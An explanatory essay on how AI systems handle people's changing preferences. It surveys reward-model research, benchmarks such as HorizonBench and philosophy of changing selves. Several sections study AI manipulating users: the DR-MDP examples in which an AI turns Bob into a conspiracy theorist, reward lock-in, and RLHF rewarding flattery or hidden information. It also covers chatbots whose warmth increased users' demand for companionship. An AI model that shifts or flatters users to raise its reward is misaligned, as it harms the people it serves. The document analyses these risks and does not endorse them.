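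The same paper tested the problem on data from the AI company Anthropic, in which annotators had judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on both together. They then used jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each model scored the harmful answer above the safe one:

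| Training data | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy at judging helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, one score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Both, a range of scores, judged by the bottom of the range | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The last row shows their remedy, in which the model predicts a range of scores for each answer. The range is wide where the two standards conflict. Judging answers by the bottom of the range roughly halved the failures, even though the model never learned which standard an annotator had used. This caution makes sense for dangerous requests, but not for Ana's shifts, where neither pay nor family time is the safe choice.

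Some of the disagreement in the data comes from people whose own judgements are inconsistent, as many participants' were in the kidney choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), more consistent annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on a 100-point scale. Leaving out the least consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The paper leaves open whether excluding them would produce a better reward model.

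### Separate components and personal weights

According to *PEBS* (2026), a reward model that pools everyone's ratings fits an average rater who matches no actual person. Many researchers have therefore tried to tell the model who is choosing. A common design, which *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes, gives each person the reward function

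r(x, y) = w₁φ₁(x, y) + w₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and each φ is a component that scores answers in its own way, for example by how concise or formal they are. The weights w are specific to one person. This is the same kind of weighted sum as Ana's, except that the program has to learn the components as well as the weights. Because everyone shares the components, a few comparisons might be enough to estimate a new person's weights.

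Personalising reward models has so far improved predictions of people's preferences only slightly. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a personalised method on PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. The method predicted 65.3 per cent of people's choices, compared with 64.4 per cent for one reward model shared by everybody. Some of the gain came from a newer base model, because the method reached only 64.9 per cent with the older one that most of the rival methods used. Using more than two components made little difference, and most of the other personalised methods did no better than the shared model. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports an average improvement of 2.77 per cent over the previous best personalised method of the same size.

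Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested whether the personal weights were responsible for such gains. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation, then set all the deviations to zero. On Community Alignment, another large collection of ratings, this changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Even people with 250 or more comparisons gained nothing from their own weights. The personal deviations didn't help on PRISM either.

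The method can find personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers altered the PRISM data so that two groups had opposite preferences, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. The method could still have missed weaker preferences, or ones that the model represents differently. Eldagla and colleagues also found that a formatting bug had inflated the published accuracy of LoRe, a well-known personalised method. LoRe's software had put brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers, so a model could identify the preferred answer by its punctuation. With the bug fixed, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent.

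The components in Eldagla's model are also hard to interpret, because, like the objectives that Drago and colleagues recovered, they are not unique.

High scores on a personalisation test can also be misleading. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's wishes with one that ignores them. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, picked the right answer 75.9 per cent of the time in its best subject area, while reward models fine-tuned for personalisation reached at most 67.6 per cent. But Gemini saw nothing about the user, so its score reflects how far personal wishes overlap with what most people would like, and human raters had found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful in general.

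The best test with real people comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original study, they invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four versions of a Llama chatbot without knowing which was which. After one answer from each, participants chose their favourite:

| Version | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal component | 31.8% |
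| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Generic | 22.0% |
| Generic, with a description of the user in its instructions | 17.7% |

After full conversations, people rated the personalised version only 1.5 points out of 100 above the one trained on pooled ratings. The fourth version did badly mainly because it wrote shorter answers. Some of people's choices are also hard to predict. When participants both ranked and rated the same four conversations, their rankings and ratings agreed on the order of a given pair only about 79 per cent of the time.

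As a side effect, training on ratings made the chatbots more flattering and more inclined to act like a friend, and people gave higher ratings for both. A short-term rating does not show whether someone would want such a companion over several years.

### Giving recent answers more weight

Personal weights do nothing about change if the program treats a comparison from two years ago like one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, adapted DPO to make old comparisons count for less. Training normally adds up a penalty for every comparison that the chatbot gets wrong. Their method, non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), first multiplies each penalty by

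γ^(T − t − 1)

where T is the present, t is the date of the comparison and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.95, the newest comparisons count in full, those 20 steps older count for 36 per cent and those 50 steps older for 8 per cent. As γ approaches 1, the method turns back into ordinary DPO.

The researchers tested NS-DPO on Llama 2, an older open language model, using simulated changes of preference. In one test, the preferred answers to questions about world affairs moved gradually from those typical of Americans to those typical of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO predicted the final preferences more than 60 per cent of the time, and ordinary DPO about 55 per cent. In other tests, the earlier and later preferences came from two different reward models. NS-DPO's advantage was largest, at up to 20 percentage points, when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences,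 because ordinary DPO then learned mainly from outdated data. Adding the date to each prompt barely helped.

These results show that discounting works when preferences really have changed. In one set of tests, though, the researchers chose γ using the date of the switch, which nobody would know for a real person.

If the apparent change is noise, discounting older choices gives too little weight to good evidence. Suppose Ana has no preference between her two shifts and produces the record AAAABBBB by chance. Counting all eight choices equally gives the correct weight on pay, 0.5. With a discount factor γ of 0.8, the four recent Bs make up 71 per cent of the total, and the estimate falls to about 0.28, which wrongly implies that Ana prefers family time.

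Discounting older comparisons loses information, though the loss is hard to see in large datasets. Son and colleagues found that NS-DPO did as well as ordinary DPO when preferences had not changed, but they used 10,000 comparisons. With 100 equally sized batches and γ at 0.95, discounting leaves about as much information as 38 batches would, which makes random error about 60 per cent larger. That increase matters little with thousands of comparisons but a great deal with the few dozen that one person might provide. Discounting also applies the same rate to all values, whether or not they have changed. If Ana has hated night work for ten years, her old choices are still good evidence of that, even if how much she cares about pay changed last month.

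### Adjusting the weights after each choice

A chatbot trained with NS-DPO keeps the same preferences until the company trains it again. An assistant could instead update its estimate of a person's weights as it works. Cai and colleagues' method contains the basic step, which is to start with weights that suit most people and then move them a little in the direction that makes the new person's choices more probable.

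Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0.5 on pay and 0.5 on family time, and uses a step size of 0.1. When Ana takes shift A, the weights move to 0.6 and 0.4. If she then takes shift B, they move to 0.48 and 0.52. The second change is larger because the assistant by then predicted that she would take A.

Cai and colleagues use this step to learn a new user's preferences from a few examples. Repeating it after every choice would let an assistant follow preference drift, but the step size raises the same difficulty as γ. A large step makes the assistant react to noise, and a small one makes it slow to follow real changes. Eldagla and colleagues had trouble with noise when they learned new users' deviations from the shared weights. With five comparisons per user, predictions were 1.2 percentage points less accurate than with the shared weights, and even with 50 they were no better. *P-GenRM*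 instead writes several scoring schemes for the current user when judging and combines their results.

Most public chatbots do not update their weights for each user. Kirk and colleagues note that companies usually add information about the user to the chatbot's instructions instead. The chatbot then has to detect changes in the user's preferences from the text of past conversations.

### HorizonBench

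*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can handle changing preferences. Real conversations rarely show when or why a preference changed, so the researchers invented users whose preferences they controlled. To make the changes realistic, they first surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale. They also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated those six again two weeks later.

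Of the 470 planned events that went ahead and had complete ratings, 17.5 per cent came with a large change, meaning that two to five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. These ratings moved by 3.64 points on average. The 17.5 per cent figure probably overstates how often the events changed people's preferences, because ratings also move by chance. Li and colleagues left out cancelled or delayed plans, which could have shown how often ratings move this much without the event. Nearly all participants were under 40, and 87 per cent worked in data annotation or AI training.

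PRISM-X suggests that preferences are more stable, and it covers a longer period. When Kirk and colleagues showed people what they had written two years earlier about how AI should behave, 92 per cent agreed that it still reflected their preferences. However, it is easy to agree with one's own words, and 47 per cent chose to edit theirs.

The simulated users in HorizonBench have linked preferences, so a change in diet can also affect which restaurants they like. Each life event has a 15 per cent chance of changing between two and five of these preferences. The user mentions the event in conversation but does not say what it changed. For example, Mei Ling Chen, a simulated restaurant owner, at first likes stories when she needs encouragement. After a series of events, including a fire at her restaurant, she prefers step-by-step plans. The night before a radio debate, she asks for a boost of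 confidence. The model must choose among five replies, including a story and a three-step plan.

The benchmark has 4,245 such questions about 360 users. Each comes with six months of conversation, about as long as a 400-page book. Li and colleagues kept only questions that five language models had all answered wrongly without the history. They then tested 25 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some of the scores, in per cent, were:

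| Model | All questions | Preference unchanged | Preference changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 52.8 | 54.8 | 51.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.8 | 49.5 | 46.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41.2 | 45.3 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 34.0 | 36.0 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 24.6 | 25.7 | 23.9 |
| o3 | 16.5 | 18.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 15.4 | 12.2 |
| Average of all 25 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 25.1 |

Ten models scored below the 20 per cent expected from guessing, which is possible because the remaining questions have wrong answers that look attractive to anyone who ignores the history. Keeping questions that only three of the five models had missed raised the average score by about 12 points. The scores are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often an assistant would fail in practice.

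All 25 models did worse when a preference had changed, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong, they picked the outdated preference 29.2 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen evenly among the four wrong answers. This small excess came mostly from the histories that OpenAI's o3 wrote. There was none in the histories by Gemini 3 Flash, which supplied about half of the questions. The models also did badly on preferences that had stayed the same, so most of the difficulty in the main test has little to do with change.

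A smaller test gives much stronger evidence that models rely on outdated preferences. Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations that mattered. They gave these to GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, the newest models they tested:

| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
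| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Shorter histories did not help, so the models were not simply losing track of a long text. When they saw only the relevant conversations, about half of each model's mistakes matched the outdated preference (76 of 146 for GPT-6 Astra and 47 of 84 for Gemini 4 Argon). Both models did better with the extra sentence, which suggests that they had often failed to work out what the event implied. GPT-6 Astra still missed half of the questions when that sentence stated the answer plainly, so it must also have had trouble applying the information.

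People can usually infer a user's new preference, at least when they are shown the event that changed it. Given the user's earlier preference and what the user said about the event, at least two of three annotators picked the intended new preference on 87 per cent of 60 questions. This is easier than finding the event in six months of conversation. The right inference is also less certain in real life, because a fire could leave one person wanting a plan and another wanting comfort.

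Common memory tools did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52 to about 42 per cent when it read ten passages selected by a search program instead of the full history. A search for "encouragement" finds earlier talk about encouragement, which reflects the old preference, and misses the conversation about the fire. With Mem0, a program that builds up a memory of the user as conversations arrive, GPT-4.1 scored about 20 per cent, almost the same as with the full history. The two newest models were less accurate when they were asked to take notes on changed preferences and answer from the notes than when they read the conversations directly.

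### Indirect hints

*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a benchmark that tests whether models can pick up preferences that people only hint at. Its 100 simulated users reveal their preferences in four ways, from a plain statement to remarks about good and bad experiences spread over several conversations. The seven models tested, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, performed markedly worse as histories grew longer and hints became less direct. They also had trouble extending a preference to a new area, such as guessing that someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics might want eco-friendly cleaning products.

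RealPref also found that models did well on multiple-choice questions but scored much closer to chance when they had to say whether a single suggestion suited the user. Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer. If someone dislikes crowds, for example, three of the four options may involve crowds, and a model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. HorizonBench partly guards against such shortcuts by removing questions that models can answer without the history.

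Li and colleagues describe two other recent benchmarks that test how models handle outdated information. Memora covers histories of up to three months and deducts points when a model relies on information that is no longer true. STALE tests whether a model detects that a later remark has overturned an earlier one, and whether it rejects a question's assumption that the old situation still holds.

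HorizonBench does not let models ask the user questions, although a single sentence from the user improved accuracy by 11 to 22 points. A real assistant that heard about the fire could ask Mei Ling what kind of help she wants now. People seem to welcome being asked. Participants in PRISM-X gave an average acceptability score of 74 out of 100 to methods that ask for their preferences or ratings, and 53 to methods that infer what they want from information such as their chat history or personality.

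## Which of a person's preferences should an AI serve when they change?

Asking people what they want now doesn't help much when their answer conflicts with what they asked for earlier. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that rule and help her order fast food. Both instructions are clear, but the assistant still has to decide which one to follow. Philosophers have long debated a version of this problem that doesn't involve AI, namely how much people should care about what they used to want or will want later.

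### Parfit on past and future desires

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that he has worked for fifty years to save Venice and paid regularly into a preservation fund. Throughout, his two strongest desires were that Venice survive and that he be one of the people who save it. Then a new passion takes over and he stops caring about the city. Does he still have a reason to pay?

Parfit is arguing against the theory that people have most reason to do whatever best fulfils their desires over their whole lives. If it doesn't matter when someone has a desire, past desires count too. Suppose that stronger and longer-lasting desires count for more, and that Parfit has only a few years left. His fifty years of caring about Venice could then outweigh everything he will want from now on. In that case, it would be irrational for him to stop paying even though he will never want to pay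 again, which few people would accept.

Defenders of the theory can exclude some past desires. Someone who plans to swim when the moon rises usually wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. Other desires depended on a judgement that the person has since rejected. But neither exception covers Parfit's desire to be a poet. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted this most, even if he later stopped wanting to. He lost the desire without coming to think any less of poetry, yet it seems odd to say that he now has a strong reason to write poems. If we ignore this desire only because it is past, we accept that the timing of a desire matters, and we need a new argument for giving future desires as much weight as present ones.

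Future desires are especially hard to weigh when they depend on ideals. In an example from Thomas Nagel, a young man values spontaneity and frequent risks but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. To give both sets of values equal weight, he would have to count what he now finds worthless as heavily as what he now finds worthwhile. Parfit argues that a rational person gives priority to the ideals he accepts now. Expecting to grow wiser doesn't change this, because someone who believes that a particular later view will be better justified has in effect already adopted it.

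Parfit himself raises the main objection, that it seems arrogant to assume one's present self is the most likely to be right. He takes this seriously but points out that the same doubt would support giving weight to other people's ideals, not only to one's own at other times. His argument is also hard to apply to an AI. The young man can't treat an ideal he rejects as equal to one he accepts, but an assistant need not share his present ideals, so it could help him keep his later options open without inconsistency.

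### Experiences that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul studies choices that people can't evaluate in advance. Paul (2019) imagines that you are invited to become a vampire. You can learn as much as any human can beforehand, but you can't know what it is like to be a vampire until you are one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains that a transformative experience teaches people what it is like, which they could not have learned without having it, and changes their core preferences. L. A. Paul's main real-life example is becoming a parent. Someone deciding whether to have a child doesn't know what parenthood will be like for them, and may come to judge it by values they don't yet have.

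Several philosophers object that people can know a good deal in advance about what parenthood is like. Elizabeth Harman gives the example of caring for a much younger sibling, and Meena Krishnamurthy mentions babysitting or raising a cat. Amy Kind thinks that someone with a good enough imagination could build on the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Paul replies to Harman that if an earlier experience taught someone what parenthood is like, the transformation happened during that experience. This reply saves the definition, but it makes the theory apply to fewer choices.

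Other people's reports can help too, though Sarah Moss explains why they may not be enough. Suppose half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know which group she will be in doesn't know that her own chance is a half. An AI with records of many births could give her a better estimate. But the AI could not tell her whose values to use, because parents who say they are glad they had children may be judging by values that parenthood gave them.

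### A weighted vote among selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that people make such choices on behalf of all their selves, past, present and future. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he compares the present self to a decision-maker who will soon hand over to a successor and so has to consider the successor's values. Each self scores the options, and the person adds up the scores, weighted by how much each self counts:

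U(option) = β₁u₁(option) + β₂u₂(option) + …

Here u₁ is the first self's score for the option, β₁ is the weight on that self, and the weights add up to one. When outcomes are uncertain, the person uses their present beliefs about how likely each one is.

Suppose Ana has to sign a long contract for one of her two shifts. Her weight on pay is 0.7 now, but she expects it to fall to 0.3 when she has a child. Her present self gives shift A a score of 2.4 and shift B a score of 1.6, while her future self would give A 1.6 and B 2.4. If her present self has weight β and her future self has weight 1 − β, A totals 1.6 + 0.8β and B totals 2.4 − 0.8β. She should therefore sign for A if β is above 0.5 and for B if it is below 0.5.

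The answer depends on how much weight each of a person's selves gets. Pettigrew argues that a past or future self should usually count for more the closer it is to the present one in memories and values. He illustrates the danger of ignoring this with Aneri, who is choosing between conservation work and the police. She slightly prefers conformity to self-direction, and conservation work would suit her well. If she joined the police, she would come to value conformity more, and the job would then suit her new values very slightly better than conservation suits her present ones. If only the match between job and values mattered, she should join the police, giving up her present values for a tiny gain.

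Pettigrew also disagrees with the view that past desires never count. His example is Roshni, who benefited from her grandmother's sacrifices. It seems reasonable for Roshni to give some weight to her grandmother's wishes, and Pettigrew argues that people can owe the same to their past selves. If Parfit's younger self had given up a great deal to make his present life possible, he might owe it to that self to write a few poems.

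In *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, Burri (2022) objects that Pettigrew's theory gives little practical guidance. In one example, Fernando wants to commit a tenth of his pension to charity, but knows that after he retires he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. Giving more weight to his present self supports the donation. But the same rule tells Fernanda, whose values will change the other way, to commit her money to portraits now. Burri thinks she could reasonably side with her more generous future self. Pettigrew's formula allows either choice, because rationality requires only that the weights add up to one.

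### Working towards new values

Agnes Callard, in *Aspiration* (2018), argues that decision theory misses an important way people acquire values. Someone who finds classical music dull might take a class because she hopes to learn to love it. She doesn't yet appreciate what she is working towards, so her present values can't fully explain the effort. But she helps bring about the change herself, by trying to see a value she believes is there. Callard calls this process aspiration and considers it a distinct form of rational agency.

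This gives an assistant a good reason to help with some changes, since the student has asked for help and could stop at any time. The main difficulty is that sincere effort doesn't make the new values good, since a recruit to a cult may work just as hard to acquire its leader's values. The account also barely covers people like Fernando, whose values will change without any effort.

### Reward functions that the AI can change

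Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical model of the problem, the dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP). It adds to an ordinary MDP a set of cognitive states, written θ, that a person can be in. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how someone judges what the AI does, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each has its own reward function, R_θ, and the transition rule covers changes in the person as well as in the world:

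p(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the AI takes action a. An ordinary MDP is the special case with only one θ.

Each reward function can score any action, including actions the AI takes when the person is in a different state. For example, a sober person can have a view about how a bartender should treat him when he is drunk. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under the reward function of every state the person could reach.

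Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, and if it does nothing, he returns to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score its actions as follows:

| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the AI tries to maximise the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step, when he is still his natural self, and 100 at every step after that. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three, compared with 10, 20 and 30 for doing nothing. An AI that plans at least three steps ahead will therefore turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, which he would have hated at the start.

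Adding natural Bob's and influenced Bob's scores makes sense only if both use the same scale, and Pettigrew's weighted sum also needs this. Otherwise, natural Bob could score the change at −1,000 to reflect how bad he thinks it is, influenced Bob could raise his own score to 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop. Treating Bob's cognitive state as part of the world and writing a single reward function doesn't help, because we would still have to decide which Bob's scores to put in it.

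Carroll and colleagues assume that the AI knows every reward function and exactly how its actions will change them, so the ambiguity can't come from the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour.

### Eight ways to choose

The researchers compared eight objectives that an AI could have:

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make the person easier to please |
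| Final reward | The person at the end | It ignores what every earlier self wanted |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old preferences or make later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The selves the person would have become without the AI | It can't help people improve on those selves, and may still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often it allows the AI to do little or nothing |
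| Myopic reward | The person now, looking only one step ahead | It misses later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One self that somebody has picked as the right judge | Somebody has to pick, and the AI may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every self the person could become | Often every self agrees only on doing nothing |

For Bob, the first three objectives give very different totals over three steps:

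| Objective | AI does nothing | AI always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 30 | 100 |
| Final reward | 30 | 300 |
| Initial reward | 30 | −300 |

Real-time reward, which adds up how satisfied a person is at each moment, can favour an action that every version of that person considers second best. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems come close to using it when developers train them to maximise clicks over time. Suppose a listener always prefers jazz to pop, but hearing pop makes him rate the next song much more highly. In his usual mood he gives jazz 5 and pop 3, and after pop he gives jazz 50 and pop 40. Playing only jazz scores 5 points a song, while playing only pop scores 40 a song after the first, so the system will play mostly pop even though he prefers jazz in both moods.

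Final reward relies on hindsight, which can be a good guide. Someone may be glad, for example, that a teacher made them practise. But it gives an AI an even stronger reason to change the person's preferences if it can, because the changed person is the final judge. In Bob's case, even an AI that plans only one step ahead would show him conspiracy theories, because the Bob who judges at the end gives this 100 points. The researchers compare this objective to ordinary RLHF, in which annotators judge answers after reading them. A chatbot can get a better judgement by helping the annotator, but also by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

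Under the initial reward objective, changing a person doesn't change the preferences used to judge the AI. This protects Bob if he starts in his natural state, but it can still give the AI a reason to change people. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Derek, a case adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition will push him into poetry, which he then can't stand, and keep him there however miserable he is. The natural shifts objective has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

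For the last objective in the table, Carroll and colleagues require every self the person could become to judge the AI's policy at least as good as having no AI. This requirement is called unambiguous desirability, the "UD" in the objective's name. Among the policies that meet it, the AI picks one that it can't improve for any self without making another self worse off.

Suppose Ana could become someone who gives pay a weight of 0.7 and family time 0.3, or someone with those weights reversed. Without an assistant, she would get a work shift that scores 2 on both, so both selves would rate it 2. If the assistant found her a shift scoring 3 on pay and 1 on family time, the first self would rate it 2.4, but the second would rate it 1.6 and block it. If family time scored 1.6 instead of 1, the ratings would be 2.58 and 2.02, and both selves would accept. This rule allows an assistant to help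 people, and even to change them, as long as no version of them objects.

Natural Bob blocks the conspiracy theories, so the AI does nothing, which seems right. But every self that Bob could become has a veto, including selves that only manipulation could produce, so in harder cases the rule blocks nearly everything. If the AI could turn him into someone who hates fact-checking, that possible Bob could stop it from correcting a rumour today. The rule also uses life without the AI as the standard, and that life may be a bad one. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is often too cautious. Doing nothing is always allowed, and they suggest that if nothing else is, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

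### Lock-in and planning ahead

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it maximises initial reward by continuing to show him conspiracy theories. If he somehow returned to his natural state and asked it to stop, the best policy under initial reward would be to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the more realistic example of a therapy chatbot. Its developer learns what a client currently approves of, then trains the chatbot to earn that approval in the long run. If the client currently endorses unhealthy ways of thinking, the chatbot may encourage them, even if the client would soon have begun to question them without its help.

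Relearning a person's preferences every month or giving recent data more weight might not help, because someone the system has kept in one state will keep asking to stay there. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that if many people use assistants that hold them to their past values, a whole society's values may change more slowly.

An objective gives an AI an influence incentive when every optimal policy makes a person's preferences develop differently than they would have without the AI. This change can be an unplanned side effect. One proposed remedy is to limit how far ahead the AI plans. Under real-time reward, an AI that plans only two steps ahead leaves Bob alone, because it doesn't expect to recover the reward it would lose at first. A short horizon also rules out any manipulation that takes longer than the horizon.

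Some influence is rewarded immediately, however. Clickbait gets more clicks today but makes users trust the recommendations less, and so enjoy them less later. A system that looks only one step ahead always chooses clickbait, whereas a longer horizon would reveal the later harm. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

But a longer horizon also makes more kinds of influence possible and gives them more time to increase the AI's reward. Carroll and colleagues proved this for cases where the AI can permanently switch a person from one reward function to another. If the best average score after the switch is higher than any the AI could get without it, every policy that maximises real-time reward makes the switch once the horizon is long enough. The best horizon therefore depends on which kinds of influence are possible, and no single length prevents them all.

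### Do chatbots change what people want?

One large experiment found that a chatbot's style can change what its users want. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 British adults to talk to a version of the Llama chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions cold and formal and others warm and eager for a relationship, and randomly assigned each participant to a version. They also assigned each participant to discuss either personal matters or British politics.

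In the first conversation, people rated the warm versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But by the end of the month, users of the warm versions expressed a wish to seek AI companionship in future that was 5.8 points stronger than that of users of the cold ones (95 per cent confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5), after adjusting for their answers at the start. Talking about personal matters instead of politics raised this wish by 7.5 points. In a separate study, 1,506 people had only one conversation, and the chatbot's warmth had no clear effect on this wish a month later.

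The warm versions didn't measurably improve emotional health or social connection. Over the month-long study, 23 per cent of all participants became sadder about conversations ending while coming to like the chatbot less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effect on people's wish for companionship. The typical model released in 2025 was somewhat less warm than these versions, but closer to them than to the extremes.

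This is good evidence that weeks of conversation can shift a preference, though the shift was modest and concerned only what people wanted from AI. The researchers asked about intentions but did not check whether people later sought out AI companions. They also compared warm versions of the chatbot with cold ones, so we can't tell how much either changed people compared with using no chatbot. The warm versions weren't trained to increase demand, so the experiment didn't test whether an incentive to influence users makes a system manipulate them.

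Companies could nevertheless create such a cycle without intending to. Training on short-term ratings made the chatbots in PRISM-X more likely to act like a friend, and this experiment suggests that such behaviour makes people want more of it. The preferences a company collects next may partly reflect its own product. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) similarly argues that what a user asks next may depend on what the assistant said before. A long record of someone choosing a friendly chatbot is therefore weaker evidence of a lasting preference than it seems.

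### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Most people would object to what the AI does to Bob but not to what a good teacher does to a pupil. Keswani and colleagues, who studied changing judgements about kidney patients, suggest that AI systems should follow legitimate changes in moral preferences and may ignore illegitimate ones. This distinction was hard to apply to their own data, because the participants who came to rely on fewer features may have been clarifying their views or getting tired.

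The numbers in a DR-MDP don't capture the distinction either. Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. When she is tired, she scores a nudge at −100. Once she is energised, she scores it at 100 and wants the AI to nudge her whenever she is tired. Her scores and transitions are the same as Bob's, so if it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to influence Bob, no rule that uses only these numbers can get both cases right.

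More information might help us tell these cases apart. The reward functions in this model score the AI's actions but not the change from one reward function to another. We could ask Diana in advance whether she wants to become someone who exercises. Alice answered that kind of question when she made her rule about unhealthy food, and the music student answers it by deciding to take a class. But once influenced, Bob would approve of his own conversion, so it also matters when we ask and what has happened to the person by then.

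*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the amount of change instead. The method measures how far an AI has moved someone's preferences from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention, and caps the shift at each step and the total over time. This would prevent a sudden conversion like Bob's, and developers could apply it without settling every argument about legitimacy. But the caps treat good and bad changes of the same size alike. They could slow down a therapy that works quickly while allowing a company to make its users slightly more dependent every month until they reach the total limit.

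### Armstrong's weights and endorsements

Stuart Armstrong, who also argued that behaviour alone can't reveal what people want, offers a more detailed scheme in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately*. He wants an AI to combine all of a person's conflicting values into one reward function. The result should be adequate, meaning that it isn't disastrous by the person's current values and reflects their strong values unless other values oppose them. He thinks more elegant theories tend to leave out too much of what people care about.

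The AI first lists statements the person might agree with, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement a weight for how strongly the person holds it. It also records an endorsement, which is positive if the statement supports a particular reward and negative if the statement says that the reward should count for less. The final weight on a reward is

max(0, the sum of weight × endorsement over all statements)

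If someone holds the bacon statement with weight 0.6 and the slimness statement with weight 0.8, each with full endorsement of its own reward, the AI gives slimness priority. If they also hold "I shouldn't worry about my weight" with weight 0.3 and endorsement −1, slimness falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and bacon comes first. If that third statement had weight 0.9, the sum for slimness would be −0.1, which the formula changes to zero because someone who doesn't want to care about their weight doesn't necessarily want to get fat.

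It is harder for an AI to serve values that people haven't formed yet. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought about liposuction. They may oppose it if the AI begins its explanation with "lazy people can cheat by" and support it if the AI begins with "efficient people can optimise by". He proposes predicting the person's view in many possible futures where they think about the question, and averaging the weight they give it. The AI should consider only futures in which people develop their values without undue influence from it.

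The distinction between legitimate and illegitimate change depends mostly on that restriction, which Armstrong acknowledges he hasn't yet defined. Averaging is also a problem when someone is equally likely to end up with a weight of 0 or 1 on some value, because the AI will use 0.5, which matches neither future self. If the person also wants to agree with the AI's account of their values, the AI again has an incentive to manipulate them, this time towards 0.5.

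One reader commented that the scheme made many specific choices without explaining them. Armstrong replied that not all had deep justifications, and that people's own views about how to resolve their values should supply the justification. Another reader asked whether the AI would invent values for a man who acted entirely at random. Armstrong answered that it would probably treat him as a very strange human, since it has to start from assumptions about people.

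### Helping without a perfect rule

Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone will find a single correct objective, but they don't conclude that helpful AI is impossible. When the wishes of friends or relatives change, people help them without a theory of which self has authority, usually in ways everyone finds acceptable. Societies also hold elections even though economists have proved that no voting system can meet every reasonable requirement.

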